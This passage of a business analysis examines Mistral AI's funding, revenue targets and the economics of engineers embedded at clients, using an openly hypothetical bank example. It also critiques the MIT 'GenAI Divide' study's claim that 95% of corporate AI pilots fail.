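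### Funding, revenue and staff

Mistral has enough money to wait for Quebec. In September 2026, it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier. Mistral called it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung Electronics led the round, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity as co-leads. Mistral had also borrowed $830 million for data centres in March 2026.

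Mistral's sales are less clear. In March, Mensch said the company was on track to pass $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, and in May, Mistral said at its Paris conference that it was aiming for €1 billion in revenue in 2026. Both figures refer to future revenue. Mistral gave no revenue figure in the September announcement, although good sales would have helped to explain the valuation.

Annual recurring revenue also differs from the revenue a company earns over a year. It usually means the latest month's subscription income multiplied by twelve. If a company's monthly subscription income rises steadily from €20 million in January to €100 million in December, its annual recurring revenue at the end of the year is €1.2 billion, but it has earned only €720 million. Mistral could keep Mensch's promise about recurring revenue and still miss its revenue target for 2026.

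With the 1,000 employees Mistral had in May, the target comes to about €1 million per employee, several times what an ordinary IT consultancy earns per employee. But this figure leaves out most of what determines whether Mistral makes money, so it doesn't show that Mistral is mainly a software company or that it is very profitable.

Renting out processors can bring in a lot of revenue with few staff. The Microsoft deal could raise Mistral's revenue per employee considerably once the capacity is running, but Mistral first has to pay for buildings, electricity and Nvidia's processors. It plans to invest €4 billion in data centres in France and Sweden. Rental and software licence revenue count equally towards the target, although each euro from licences probably leaves much more profit.

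Mistral told French MPs that it was spending €1 billion on research and development this year, according to an Assemblée nationale record from the 2025–26 session. If that is the same year as the sales target, research and development would use up all the targeted revenue, leaving nothing for sales staff or the computers that serve customers. Investors are paying for Mistral's growth, which is normal for a company that trains large models, but a customer should know that before signing a ten-year contract.

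Other companies employ some of the people who get Mistral's products working for customers. Sopra Steria and Computacenter supply experts at Caisse des Dépôts, and the consultancy Accenture has a multi-year agreement to help other businesses adopt Mistral's models. These partners let Mistral sell more without hiring, in return for a share of what the customer pays.

### When does an embedded engineer pay off?

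Szczepanski (2026) argues in *Mistral AI* that Mistral has turned the relative weakness of its models into a commercial advantage by concentrating on integration, local deployment and control over data. That is a reasonable description of the strategy, which makes engineers an essential part of the product but also its least scalable part. Mistral can sell the same software to another bank at little extra cost, but an engineer can't spend the same week at two banks.

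Suppose a Canadian bank pays Mistral $25 per user per month for a licence. That price is real, but the other numbers in this example are invented. Computing and support cost Mistral $10 per user, leaving $15. An embedded engineer costs $20,000 a month, including benefits and travel, and Mistral doesn't charge separately for engineers.

In the first six months, three engineers build a pilot for 200 users. Their labour costs $360,000, and the licences contribute $18,000. In the next six months, the same engineers extend the system to 1,000 users. Their labour costs another $360,000, and the licences contribute $90,000. By the end of the first year, Mistral has lost $612,000 on the bank.

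In the second year, the system spreads to 3,000 users and needs only one engineer. From month 13, the licences contribute $45,000 a month and the engineer costs $20,000, leaving $25,000 a month to recover the earlier loss. That takes until month 37, just over three years after the engineers arrived.

The result depends mostly on whether the engineers can leave. If all three had to stay, they would cost $60,000 a month and Mistral would lose $15,000 a month, even with 3,000 users. If the bank cancelled after two years, Mistral would have lost $312,000. Mistral can avoid most of this risk by charging for the engineers' time, as many suppliers do, but then the customer pays for a pilot that fails.

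The size of the customer matters almost as much. A government agency with 300 users would contribute $4,500 a month, less than a quarter of one engineer's cost. Mistral would have to charge the agency for the engineer's work, send a partner's staff, or reuse something it had already built for another agency. Quebec therefore has a good reason to choose a problem that many agencies share. Mistral would have reason to offer a better price on an assistant that 20 agencies could use with small changes, since 20 unrelated projects would need almost 20 teams.

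Growth makes Mistral's annual results look worse before they improve. The table shows what Mistral would make or lose each year if every client signed in January and followed the same course as the bank. In one case it wins ten new clients every year, and in the other the number doubles each year from ten to 80.

| Year | Ten new clients a year | New clients double each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | –$6.1 million | –$6.1 million |
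| 2 | –$3.1 million | –$9.2 million |
| 3 | –$0.1 million | –$15.5 million |
| 4 | +$2.9 million | –$28.0 million |

In the fast-growing case, Mistral would need 310 engineers by the fourth year, compared with 60 in the other case. Its losses would keep rising even though each client eventually became profitable. Investors may be happy to fund this if they believe the clients will stay. But for at least the first few years, outsiders would have trouble distinguishing this from a company whose engineers never manage to leave their clients. The best evidence would be the number of engineers Mistral still has at clients who signed three years ago, which it doesn't publish.

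A bank that learns to run a downloaded open-weight model without help may stop paying for licences in month 20, before Mistral has recovered its costs. This gives Mistral a reason to sell software around the model that the bank would miss if it stopped paying. The bank could ask for a contract that sets a date for handing the system over to its own staff and withholds the last payment until they have updated it by themselves.

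### The MIT study of failed pilots

Janiewicz argued that embedded engineers get customers past the pilot stage, and Hemmadi cited a 2025 MIT study of corporate AI pilots alongside that argument. The study became famous for the poorly supported claim that 95% of these pilots fail, a rate that would make Mistral's engineers seem well worth their price.

The study is *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) at NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Fortune (2025), whose article made the study famous, instead reported 150 interviews and 350 employees surveyed.

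The 95% figure comes from the results for AI tools built for a specific task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully implemented one. An implementation counted as successful only if users or executives had noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers define success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable results, and they looked at financial returns six months after the pilot.

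The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) points out that 80% of the organisations had never run a pilot of this kind, so these figures don't show that 95% of pilots failed. Among those that had run one, 5 out of 20, or a quarter, succeeded. Many of the rest may also have got something useful from their projects, because a tool that broke even or needed a year to pay off would have counted as a failure. BigDATAwire also raised this problem.

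The sample is also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. For three successes out of 52, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%, and that assumes a random sample, which this wasn't. Wiblin's figure of a quarter rests on only about ten organisations. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, objected that the researchers didn't explain how they arrived at 95%, according to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025). The researchers also appear to have been careless, since they put the share of AI budgets going to sales and marketing at 50% in one place and about 70% in another.

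They also had an interest in the outcome. They concluded that companies need AI systems that remember and learn from feedback, and named NANDA's own technology as part of the solution. Wiblin reports that all four were working on AI agents. They should have disclosed this interest clearly, though it doesn't make them wrong.

A less famous result is more relevant to Janiewicz: projects with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that organisations built themselves. This appears to support her, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that only a quarter of the pilots succeeded, since the overall rate should lie between those two figures. The researchers probably used a looser definition of success for the comparison. They also warn that organisations which hire partners may differ from those that don't, for example in how good they are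 at purchasing. A company with a clear problem and a large budget might have succeeded with or without a partner.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of embedded engineers, because an outside partner could be a supplier who sends three people for a year or one who sells a finished product and answers emails. The study partly contradicts Janiewicz. It found that tools needing extensive customization often stalled in the pilot phase, while those that were easy to set up and quickly useful did better, but also that successful buyers demanded deep customization. Both findings could be true if the best projects start with something small and adapt it over time, but the study doesn't test this.

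It therefore supports Janiewicz's claim only weakly, if at all. It is also out of date, since companies ran those pilots with 2024 and early 2025 models, which were far less capable than today's.

BNP Paribas provides more direct evidence. The bank started working with Mistral in 2023, runs the models on its own premises, and had extended its platform to 65,000 users by May 2026. A bank representative said that AI agents had cut the share of incomplete files in its customer identity checks from 80% to 10% and reduced processing time from weeks to days. This work went beyond a pilot, and it is the same kind Janiewicz wants to sell to Canadian banks. But the figures come from a testimonial shown at Mistral's conference, and nobody has published how many engineers the work required.
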